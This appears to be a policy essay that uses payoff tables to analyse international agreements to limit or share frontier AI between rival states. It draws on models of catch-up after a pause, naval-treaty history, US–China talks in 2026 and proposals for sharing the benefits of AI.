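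Supporters of an American race to superintelligence believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, a rival has a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system able to defeat any army would also be disastrous if its makers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a sensible government would not want to build superintelligence if it trusted its rival not to.

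In their example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival will choose to build. But if inspections reduced the 20% to 5%, the same government would hold back, since 5% is less than 10%.

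The example includes only dangers, so a state loses nothing by going without superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman reduce this problem by limiting their agreement to superintelligence. They expect civilian AI to continue, and think inspectors could distinguish it from a superintelligence project, which would need the largest data centres. A state could therefore keep much of AI's absolute value. It would still lose whatever superintelligence would have added, and the forecasts of explosive growth depend on systems of roughly that kind.

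Their conclusion also relies on the military assumption. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. States would have less reason to race, but rivals would also have less reason to attack, and a government might think a modest lead was worth the risk.

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates where one game turns into the other. Suppose a country that builds superintelligence alone causes a catastrophe with probability p and otherwise wins, and that a catastrophe is n times as bad as winning is good. Building it is worth (1 − p) − np, compared with 0 if nobody builds it. The two are equal when

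p = 1 / (1 + n)

Above that probability, a country no longer wants to build if its rival has stopped, and the game is a trust dilemma. The threshold is 50% if a catastrophe would be as bad as winning is good, 10% if it would be nine times as bad, and 1% if it would be 99 times as bad. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect the threshold, because a country can't lose to a rival that isn't racing.

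The value of winning does matter, and the post combines absolute and positional benefits in that one number. A reader objected that winning might be worth much more than the post assumes, because rapid progress could mean the difference between a national leader dying of old age and living more or less forever. The author replied that few people in government take this into account. If they began to, n would fall and the threshold would rise.

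So the disagreement is mostly about whether a state would still want to develop AI if it were sure that its rival would not. In the running example, a lone developer gets 100 before subtracting shared harm. With harm of 50 it still comes out ahead, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose instead that the chance of catastrophe is 11% if one state develops AI and 14% if both do, so the expected harm is 110 or 140. The type of game then depends on the size of the absolute gain:

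| Absolute gain | Both develop | Lone developer | State that holds back alone | Neither develops | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −80 | −10 | −130 | 0 | Trust dilemma |
| 80 | −60 | 10 | −130 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 150 | 10 | 80 | −130 | 0 | Deadlock |

Even in a trust dilemma, holding back can require a lot of trust. In the top row, holding back leaves a state 10 better off than developing AI if its rival also holds back, but 50 worse off if its rival goes ahead. It should hold back only if it is at least 50/60, or 83%, sure that its rival will too.

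Katzke and Futerman's illustrative numbers require far less trust. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the state that held back gets 0. (Their printed table matches this only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) By the same arithmetic, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. Their claim that inspections could be far from perfect holds for these numbers, but not for every trust dilemma.

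The table also shows how an agreement could fail without any change in the danger or the rival's behaviour. If researchers found that the next generation of AI would probably cure several common cancers, the absolute gain might rise from 60 to 80. Each state would then have a reason to cheat on an agreement it had been happy to keep. If the gain rose to 150, both might openly ask to end it.

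## When the rivals are unequal or the renunciation is incomplete

Real rivals are seldom level. Suppose A would stay ahead of B if both developed frontier AI, and that its lead would be worth 20 to A and cost B 20. The two positional values add up to zero, but neither is zero, so the two states no longer gain equally from renouncing AI. With an absolute gain of 60 each and shared harm of 80, the values are:

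| | Leader (A) | Follower (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both develop | 60 + 20 − 80 = 0 | 60 − 20 − 80 = −40 |
| Neither develops | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from renouncing | 0 | 40 |

A has no reason to sign an agreement, but B could pay it to. If B pays 20, A ends up with 20 instead of the 0 it would get in a race, and B ends up with −20 instead of −40. Any payment between 0 and 40 would benefit both.

More generally, let a be the absolute gain, H the shared harm and s the size of the leader's edge. Renouncing is worth H − a − s to the leader and H − a + s to the follower. The sum, 2(H − a), does not depend on s, so a bigger lead changes who benefits from an agreement but not the total benefit. If A's edge were 30, A would lose 10 by renouncing and B would gain 50, so B would have to compensate A with at least 10.

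### Who pays whom

People usually imagine the leader compensating the follower, which makes sense if the leader keeps its AI and wants the follower to stay out. In the earlier example, A gets 50 if it develops AI alone, and B gets −70. Compared with a race, A gains 50 and B loses 30, so A could pay B 40, leaving each 10 better off.

If A gives up its AI too, A loses its edge, while B escapes both the danger and the disadvantage of being behind, which is why B pays. Their combined value is also higher, at 0, compared with −20 if only A develops AI and −40 if both do.

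B would be the one paying only if the two governments roughly agreed on the danger. Suppose A estimates the shared harm at 100 and B estimates it at 30. A then expects to lose 20 in a race and B expects to gain 10, so A would have to pay B between 10 and 20 to stop racing.

The two governments also have to agree on who will be ahead. If B expects to overtake A and win the edge of 20, both value the race at 0 and neither will pay the other. The United States and China may be close to this position. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the former American security official Chris McGuire thinks that the United States has the advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation.

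This also assumes that B can pay A without strengthening it. A could spend the 20 on missiles, so B might prefer to offer something with less military use. If A privately wants to stop anyway, it can pretend it wants to race so that B will pay.

The payment also changes how much each state is tempted to cheat. Suppose either state could still get 50 by secretly developing AI alone. Without a payment, each gets 0 by complying, so cheating brings an extra 50. If B pays the 20 in instalments that stop when anyone cheats, A gains only 30 by cheating and B gains 70. Inspectors would then have more reason to watch B.

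A may have its own reason to stop, because a rival that fears for its survival might attack before A's lead becomes overwhelming. If A put the chance of an attack at 5% and its own loss from one at 400, the race would be worth 20 less to A, and A would gain 20 by renouncing even without a payment.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest a different way to reduce this danger. The United States could develop powerful AI but show convincingly that it would not use it to threaten other nations' survival. That would keep the absolute gains but do nothing about accidents. The promise is also hard to believe, because a penalty that looks heavy today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made far stronger, and the officials who made the promise may no longer be in charge. Patell and Guest think the strategy is more workable if rivals are unsure that such dominance is possible,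 because those rivals would need less reassurance.

### Abolishing, freezing and delaying

Two states can *abolish* frontier AI by getting rid of the systems they have and building no more. They can *freeze* it by keeping their present systems but building nothing stronger. Or they can *delay* the race by agreeing on a freeze that ends on a set date.

Suppose existing systems already provide 15 of the 60 in absolute gains, 5 of A's edge of 20, and 5 of the 80 in harm. Suppose also that a five-year delay gives researchers time to halve the harm to 40, after which the race resumes. At a discount rate of 3%, and ignoring whatever existing systems provide during the delay, the options compare as follows:

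| | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Race now | 0 | −40 |
| Abolish | 0 | 0 |
| Freeze | 15 + 5 − 5 = 15 | 15 − 5 − 5 = 5 |
| Delay, then race | (60 + 20 − 40) / 1.03⁵ = 34.5 | (60 − 20 − 40) / 1.03⁵ = 0 |

Both states prefer a freeze to abolition, and neither has to compensate the other to accept it. A keeps its current edge of 5 but gives up its hope of a larger one. If A's edge were 15, B would get −5 from a freeze and prefer abolition.

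A likes the delay best, but B prefers the freeze. So two governments that both want to avoid a race now can still disagree about what to do instead. But if B expected to catch up with A during the five-year delay, each state would get 60 − 40 = 20 afterwards, worth about 17 today, and B would want the delay too.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a long delay called Plan A. As Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040.

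Abolition is the hardest of these agreements to check. Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a state may be unable to prove it has deleted every copy of a trained model, even if it has. A copy of one of the best openly available models takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a few are enough to run it. After an apparently complete abolition, each state could reasonably suspect the other of keeping a copy.

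A freeze is easier to verify because inspectors can concentrate on large training runs, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few data centres. But it may not keep the rivals' relative positions fixed for long.

### A secret advance

Suppose the leader is six months ahead when both countries stop, and the follower then secretly carries on. One might expect it to catch up in six months. In Gan's model of AI progress it takes 12, because the follower had been getting most of its progress by learning from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. If both had been moving at a constant speed before the halt, the catch-up time is the lead multiplied by

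(1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the follower's progress from learning divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. When u is 4, the formula gives (5 × 1.609) / 4, or about 2, so a six-month lead takes a year to close.

The visible gap stays the same during a mutual pause, but both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speeds up with the square root of computing power, so research capacity doubles every year. The later a secret programme starts, the faster it catches up:

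| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 |
| 6 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 5.74 |

If inspectors need ten months to find a secret programme, they will find it before the follower overtakes the leader if it begins at the start of the pause, but not if it begins a year later.

These numbers come from an illustrative calibration and are not estimates of how fast any real country could catch up. Gan took the six-month lag and the initial 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, whose figures are judgments. In the model, the catch-up time shrinks whenever the follower's research capacity keeps growing during the pause, so that result is less sensitive to the inputs.

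Faster catch-up also makes the agreement more expensive, because inspectors have less time and must search harder. In Gan's main example, the two countries stop paying for enough monitoring after month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this to month 31.8, while computing power that doubles every three months instead of six brings it forward to month 10.9.

Pauses between near equals are harder to police. At the start of a pause, a follower with as many chips as the leader but six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months by cheating. If the two were level, a secret advance would put the cheating state ahead immediately. Equal states don't need to argue about who pays whom, but they have less time to respond if one cheats.

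Overtaking a paused leader may not bring a lasting advantage, however. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that pauses for the full 36 months. The leader then restarts and still reaches the model's final milestone first, because the follower, once ahead, has nobody to learn from and does research much more slowly. A breakout is therefore decisive only if the follower can do something important with a temporary lead, such as win a war.

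Barnett's plan for restraining AI would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and send new chips only there, which would make a secret programme harder to start. A cap on the total number of chips would limit the growth in computing power, but it would also leave hospitals and firms with less of it for the AI they already use.

### A state outside the agreement

If A and B both renounce AI but a third state continues, each is in the same position as a state that holds back alone, which was worth −70 in the earlier example. That is worse than racing each other, so both would want to restart.

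Few countries could build frontier AI today, but the number may grow even if nobody exports another chip. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train now, an equivalent model in two years would take about 11,000 chips at the lowest rate and about 28 at the highest.

An agreement to halt development would probably have to restrict research as well as chips, and research is harder to check. Barnett thinks the signatories might manage a few holdouts through diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, but not if the holdouts had large stocks of untracked chips. Governments that expect a ban also have a reason to stockpile chips before it starts.

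### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning large new battleships. The United States had the money to outbuild the others, but invited them to a conference in Washington instead. In February 1922, the three countries, along with France and Italy, signed a treaty that limited the total tonnage of their *capital ships* (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers.

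| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The ratio for the three largest navies was therefore 5:5:3. With a few exceptions, the signatories also promised not to start building new capital ships for ten years. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, had opened the conference by proposing that these three navies scrap 66 ships, some of them unfinished, totaling nearly 1.9 million tons. The final terms kept most of this plan.

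The savings were large. Japan's navy took up about a third of the national budget in 1921, and naval spending fell by roughly half over the next few years.

But many Japanese naval officers hated the ratio. They had wanted 70% of American tonnage and got 60%. Their planners reckoned that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed to be about one and a half times as strong as the defending fleet. The American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's at 70% and 1.67 times at 60%, so by their reasoning Japan could defend itself at 70% but not at 60%. Japanese critics also resented a treaty that publicly ranked their country below Britain and the United States.

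Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60% partly because he thought Japan would fall further behind in an unrestricted race. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams, so Hughes knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept.

In return, Japan got an agreement that it, the United States and Britain would not build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam. The United States kept its larger fleet, but without strong bases nearby, its battleships were less of a threat to Japan.

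Competition soon moved to other ships. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit their number, and the navies built many up to the permitted size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on cruiser numbers, but a treaty signed in London in 1930 capped them. The United States and Japan also converted unfinished capital ships into large aircraft carriers. Two of these carriers, Japan's *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

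Germany was outside the Washington treaty, although the peace settlement of 1919 restricted its navy. In 1929 it began building a ship, officially of 10,000 tons, with 11-inch guns, which were far more powerful than a cruiser's. France responded with a battlecruiser-sized ship, and Italy responded to France with larger battleships. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, which expired at the end of 1936.

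The treaty still stopped most battleship building for more than a decade, which is a good result for an agreement between rivals. But battleships were easier to give up than frontier AI because they had little value except against other navies. Suppose a battleship programme costs each state 30, and the leader gains an edge worth 20 while the follower loses 20. The race is then worth −10 to the leader and −50 to the follower, so both gain by stopping, even with no payment between them and no fear of catastrophe. With frontier AI, each state that stops also gives up 60 in absolute gains. Compliance is also harder to check, because inspectors could count battleships in a harbour, whereas an AI model can be copied onto a disk.

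### The United States and China

As of December 2026, the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to renounce any of it. They held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

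Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA that each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other.

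Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but he gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue also met separately in November.

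Bessent described a more specific understanding, that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. It does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how it would work. If both countries keep to it, it would restrict how their armies use AI but not how good their AI can become. The incident channel might reduce harm to both countries, also without requiring either to give up a lead.

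Both governments are still competing over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports Bessent as saying that American companies must keep their lead. China threatened countermeasures. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

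### Amodei's pacing proposal

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower AI development. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

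Pacing is closer to delay than to renunciation, because countries would still get stronger AI and most of its absolute benefits, but later. But if only American companies slowed down, the United States would lose positional value.

In Gan's model, a leader that stopped completely while its follower kept racing could stay ahead for at most 12 months, the time the follower needs to catch up. A leader that only slows down can keep its lead for longer, provided it advances at least as fast as the follower's own research.

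But slowing down in the wrong way could make everyone less safe. If the leader slows development whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling, the chance of a catastrophe in Gan's calibration rises from 80% in a full-speed race to 97%, even though the leader's systems become safer. The ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end of the race, when AI is most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up with a dangerous system of its own. If the leader instead devotes 5% of its computing power to making AI more capable and 25% to safety throughout, the chance falls to 41%.

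Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has implied that the industry does not need a general slowdown. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay one of its models over safety and security concerns. The delay shows that a company can wait voluntarily, but one that waits alone risks losing customers to competitors that don't. Companies that agree to slow down together could be accused of breaking competition law unless governments approve the arrangement.

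Governments may not want to agree to limits on frontier AI. According to VOA, Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", though his talk of joint guardrails suggests he might accept a bargain with China alone.

A bargain could also conflict with Anthropic's call in May for a longer American lead. In Gan's calibration, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. To gain those roughly three months, the United States would have to restrict China further while asking it to cooperate.

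## What benefit-sharing can and cannot replace

Ignoring shared harm, A falls from 60 to −20 in the running example if it alone gives up frontier AI. Once spillovers are counted, half of that loss is absolute and half is positional.

B can make up for A's absolute loss by sharing what its AI produces. If A's hospitals, firms and laboratories got as much from B's systems as they would have got from A's own, A's spillovers would rise from 20 to 60 and its total from −20 to 20. A would still be 40 short of where it started, because sharing these benefits doesn't narrow B's lead.

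Few real offers would restore the full 60. How close B could get depends on whether it shares resources, access or profits.

### Resources, access and profits

Computing power is probably the most flexible resource B could share, because A can use it to train, adapt or run models. Sharing resources also does the most to preserve A's own AI industry, because A's engineers would still have work and could build systems for its language and health service. But Dennis and colleagues point out that each resource is worth little without the others. Chips don't help a country whose engineers have left, and reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were staying there in 2022.

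If A has just renounced frontier AI, it could use the chips that run its hospital software to restart its old programme. B would therefore probably rather lend A computing power in B's own data centres, where B can check what A is doing and cut off its access. A would then have the capacity but would depend on B for it.

Access to finished systems restores absolute gains most directly. A's doctors could use B's model through an app, or A's software could connect to the model on B's computers. Either way, A avoids the cost of research but loses most of the profits and has no guarantee that the supply will last. In January 2025, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia or five other members of the United Nations.

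A would be safer if it could download the model, because B can't take back a copy. But A would need its own chips to run it, and the copy would fall behind as B's models improved. B would also lose its best means of preventing misuse.

A share of the profits is the easiest benefit to spend. A could use the money to replace lost tax revenue, retrain engineers or buy access to B's AI. But A couldn't buy a treatment that B refused to sell, and the money wouldn't give A a domestic industry.

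Promises to share profits have a poor record so far. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would commit to giving away part of any profits above a very high threshold. OpenAI began with a similar rule that capped its investors' returns, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap. Governments do little better with foreign aid. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7% of national income.

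A could ask for shares in B's AI companies instead of a fixed sum. If A owned a tenth of the companies and their yearly profits rose from 100 to 500, A's share of the profits would rise from 10 to 50. This would partly insure A against AI becoming more valuable than expected, though B's government could still tax or block the dividends.

The risk that B will stop sharing reduces the value of any of these offers. Suppose the benefits are worth 40 a year, and after each year there is a 10% chance that B ends them for good. Over ten years A can expect about 261, not 400. A may even be worse off than if B had never offered anything, because A will have closed its own programme and built its hospitals' systems around B's.

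A also needs to check that B is offering something new. Much of AI's benefit may spread through ordinary trade, which the 20 in spillovers already includes. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful state could restrict technology that others could otherwise buy, then offer to ease the restrictions as benefit-sharing. If B cut A's spillovers from 20 to 5 and then offered to restore the lost 15, A would end up no better off than before the cut.

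### Whether money can make up for lost position

A large enough payment could in principle make up for A's loss of position. After full sharing A has 20, so another 40 would bring it back to 60. But B would then have 100 − 40 = 60, the same as when both states were developing AI. Even if sharing took nothing from B, it would have no reason to make the deal.

Shared harm gives them a reason, because one programme is less dangerous than two. With the earlier figures, the expected harm to each state is 80 if both develop AI and 50 if only one does, and each gets −20 from a race. If A stops and B shares fully, A gets 60 − 40 − 50 = −30 and B gets 100 − 50 = 50. Benefits alone leave A 10 worse off than racing, but any payment from B to A between 10 and 70 would leave both states better off than racing. If B paid 40, each would have 10.

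So a payment can compensate A for falling behind, but it does not remove A's weakness. Removing that weakness would also remove B's lead, since A's loss of 40 and B's gain of 40 come from the same gap. B would therefore rather give A something that leaves the gap in place, but A may not want a payment if B can still threaten it.

Money is least useful against a threat to A's survival, because a conqueror can take the money back. Suppose B's lead creates a 5% chance that A will lose its independence. If A values its independence at 400, the expected loss is 20, which B could cover. If A values it at 10,000, the expected loss is 500, five times what B gains from being the only developer. Some governments would refuse to name a figure, but they do accept small risks to their survival, since no country spends its whole income on defence. The claim that survival has no price is therefore more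 convincing for a large risk than for a small one.

The payments also have to continue, because A could take a single payment at the start and then restart its programme. B pays because A could otherwise restart, but that threat weakens as B moves further ahead. Once A has no hope of catching up, B can stop paying.

### Why sharing knowledge can hold where money fails

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) look for a bargain that avoids this problem. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't using it for weapons. The paper is a preliminary draft, and no journal version seems to have appeared.

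In the model, two states each have a stock of AI knowledge, counted in units, and one is ahead. In every period, each state decides whether to do research. Research lowers its payoff by 1 and may produce one new unit of knowledge, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. The race ends when a discovery leads to "transformative AI", at a time neither state can predict. From then on, the state that got there first receives a benefit in every period and the other takes a loss.

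Smaller advances are also worth something along the way. If a unit of knowledge is worth 10 per period, a state that has it alone gets all 10, and if both states have it, each gets 5. By the parity test, half the value of having a discovery alone is absolute and half is positional. The final prize is different because only one state can win it.

Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and the leader gives it one older unit whenever the leader makes a discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the laggard does any research, or the leader makes a discovery and shares nothing, they go back to racing.

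The leader is then certain to win the prize and no longer has to worry about accidents in the laggard's laboratories. The laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research. In exchange for the leader's knowledge, the laggard gives up any chance of coming first, so the deal does not replace its position.

Suppose the leader is four units ahead, and the laggard would give up racing if it were eight behind (these numbers are invented). If the leader pays in cash, the gap grows with each discovery, and after four more the leader can safely stop paying. The laggard expects this, so it would restart its research when it was seven behind. The leader expects that too, so it would stop paying when the gap was six. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, back to the initial four, so they never make the deal. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the gap stays at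 four and the laggard can always threaten to restart its research.

Sharing knowledge isn't always better than paying cash. Stafford and Trager find that sharing works and cash fails when small advances come quickly but the final breakthrough is probably far off. If discoveries are slow, the laggard may expect enough years of payments to accept cash, and for some parameter values in their model only cash works.

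The size of the gap between the leader and the laggard also matters. If small advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being offered a share. If they are worth more, even a distant laggard prefers doing research to getting nothing, so the leader has to share to stop it. The leader may be willing to share only if the laggard has a real chance of overtaking it, but a laggard whose chance is too good would rather race for the prize than accept a share.

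In one of the paper's numerical examples, winning is worth 1 per period and losing costs 4. The laggard refuses the deal if the gap is one unit, both states accept if it is two, and the leader refuses if it is three or more. When losing costs only 1, the leader refuses at every gap because it has less to fear from a race. In Gan's model of a pause, a bigger prize makes states more tempted to cheat, but here it can make a bargain possible. If small advances are too valuable, there is no gap at which both states accept.

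The leader may also share for safety. If accidents are harmful enough, it will share even with a laggard that could never catch up, just to stop the laggard's experiments.

For some values, the deal can survive even if the leader can't see secret research, or if the laggard can't tell when the leader has made a discovery. Measuring the knowledge is a bigger problem, since nobody can count AI research in units. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. A two-year delay, for example, would be easy to check, but if progress sped up, two-year-old knowledge would fall further behind the frontier.

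Sharing too much could increase the danger to everyone by helping a laggard catch up with the leader. In a related model from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

The model's ending is probably its weakest point when applied to AI. Neither state has any further moves after the breakthrough, and the laggard keeps the income from everything it has learned. In reality, the winner might be strong enough to take that income away.

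### Sharing power

The easiest way to tell benefit-sharing from power-sharing is to ask how much the shared resource would help the recipient in a conflict with the giver. The United States gives China data on objects in orbit to prevent satellite collisions, and that data would hardly help China in a war. An unrestricted model, with the chips to run it, could help a great deal. Money falls in between, because a large enough sum can buy weapons.

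Access that the giver can withdraw doesn't strengthen the recipient in a conflict, and may weaken it. If B raises A's spillovers from 20 to 60 through services that A can't replace, B can threaten to take away 60 instead of 20. A generous offer can therefore give A more medicine but leave it less free to oppose B.

A *security guarantee* deals with position more directly. B could promise not to attack A, or a third country could promise to defend it. Suppose 25 of the 40 that A loses by falling behind come from the danger of war. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that the guarantor would keep its word, the guarantee removes about 15 of the loss. It does not reduce A's losses from lower prestige or from B's economic leverage.

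The objection is that guarantees are hardest to believe when A needs them most. B's own promise has the same weakness as the restraint Patell and Guest propose, and a third country's promise is worth little if B's AI has made that country's army obsolete.

*Shared control* would give A either a say over B's AI or a version of it that B can't take back. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would enforce agreed rules on how AI chips work. B could put its model on these devices in A's territory. A could then use the model in private but couldn't look inside it, and B couldn't cut off A's access. The devices could also block any large training run unless several states approved it. A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), adds the option of a cap on each state's AI capabilities.

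Both states would have to trust that the other couldn't tamper with the devices, and Dennis and colleagues think controls built into chips need much more research. A veto also creates leverage. For example, A could hold up a medical model that B's patients need until B gave way on a trade dispute. The companion paper accepts that even completely equal general-purpose AI would not prevent every dangerous shift in the balance of power.

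In a *joint laboratory*, A and B would develop frontier AI together and both use the results. If they shared everything equally, each would get the full 60 in absolute gains and neither would be ahead. If one laboratory is as dangerous as one national programme, the expected harm to each is 50 and each ends up with 10. That is better than the −20 from a race or the 0 from mutual renunciation.

But the laboratory has to be somewhere. If it were in B, B's government could send in soldiers and keep the systems for itself, leaving A with −70. Writing q for the chance of this, the laboratory is worth

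10(1 − q) − 70q = 10 − 80q

to A. A should prefer mutual renunciation if q is above 12.5%, and even a race is better for A if q is above 37.5%. Splitting the chips between the two countries would help, although each state's scientists could still take what they had learned home and start a secret programme.

A laboratory shared only among allies is more realistic but solves a different problem. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a project led by the United States with allied governments and companies. The partners could share costs and resources, and adversaries might fear a surprise attack less than if the project were purely American. The paper lists joint decisions, access to the results and security as disadvantages for Washington. Even if the partners resolved all of these issues, China would still be outside the project and behind in AI.

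### When nobody has frontier AI to share

Benefit-sharing requires somebody to produce the benefits. If A and B both renounce frontier AI, neither has frontier medicines or services to give the other, however generous they are. Leaving shared harm aside, the choices for A are:

| | Absolute gains | Loss from being behind | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stops, B continues | 20 | −40 | −20 |
| A stops, B continues and shares fully | 60 | −40 | 20 |
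| Both stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A government that trusted B completely might even prefer to stop alone and live on B's AI.

After a mutual halt, the two states could still share money, ordinary medical research and the AI they already have. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that broad limits would sacrifice potential benefits, so most proposals expect the limits to end at some point.

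A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, shows how much AI a halt might leave in use. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would stop the training of more capable general systems but let people go on using today's. Their limits depend on how many arithmetic operations developers use to train a model:

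| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as many operations as the top limit allows, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as many. Developers could keep adapting models that existed before the treaty, but with no more than 10²³ operations. Owners of chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in monitored facilities.

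The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, but it leaves room for *narrow AI*, meaning systems built for one kind of task. The treaty's technical body could allow larger training runs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests.

These exceptions could greatly reduce what each state loses from a halt. Suppose existing systems provide 15 of the 60 in absolute gains, as in the earlier example of a freeze, and permitted narrow systems provide another 15. Each state then gives up 30 instead of 60, so the treaty is worth having if it removes more than 30 in expected harm. If the halt lasted 20 years and the missing gains arrived afterwards, they would be worth 16.6 today at a discount rate of 3%, and each state would lose only 13.4.

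Nobody knows how much of AI's benefits narrow AI would preserve. If forecasts of explosive growth are right, most of the gain would come from the general systems that the treaty would ban. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan gives up beneficial capabilities and may last for decades. They think a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify it, but a government that puts the chance far lower may disagree.

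The treaty would also give the two leading states, the United States and China, a new kind of position. They would give up their race with each other but gain control over everyone else's AI. They would be the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, and each could veto decisions by the technical body. A developer in Brazil who wanted to train a medical model with 10²³ operations would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

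### Contenders and other states

Most countries have almost no chance of leading in frontier AI, so they give up much less by renouncing it than a contender does. Suppose A and a poorer country, C, are both deciding whether to stop while B continues. A is sure to succeed if it goes ahead, and success is worth 80 more to it than stopping, with half of that value positional. C would gain the same 80 but has only a 2% chance of succeeding, so its option to build is worth 0.02 × 80 = 1.6. An offer of services worth 5 would more than compensate C for stopping but would fall far short of the 80 that A would give up.

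For a country like C, the value of frontier AI is almost all absolute. C will be behind the leaders whether or not it signs an agreement, but it can hope for better crops, schools and hospitals. Benefit-sharing suits it well, although C still has to worry about depending on one supplier and about a neighbour getting better terms.

Getting the benefits to people is harder in poor countries than in A. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model on its developer's computers cost about $18 a month, which Dennis and colleagues put at 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices were falling quickly, but cheaper models don't help people without an internet connection, and only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with internet infrastructure and narrow applications for health and farming, because these carry little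 security risk.

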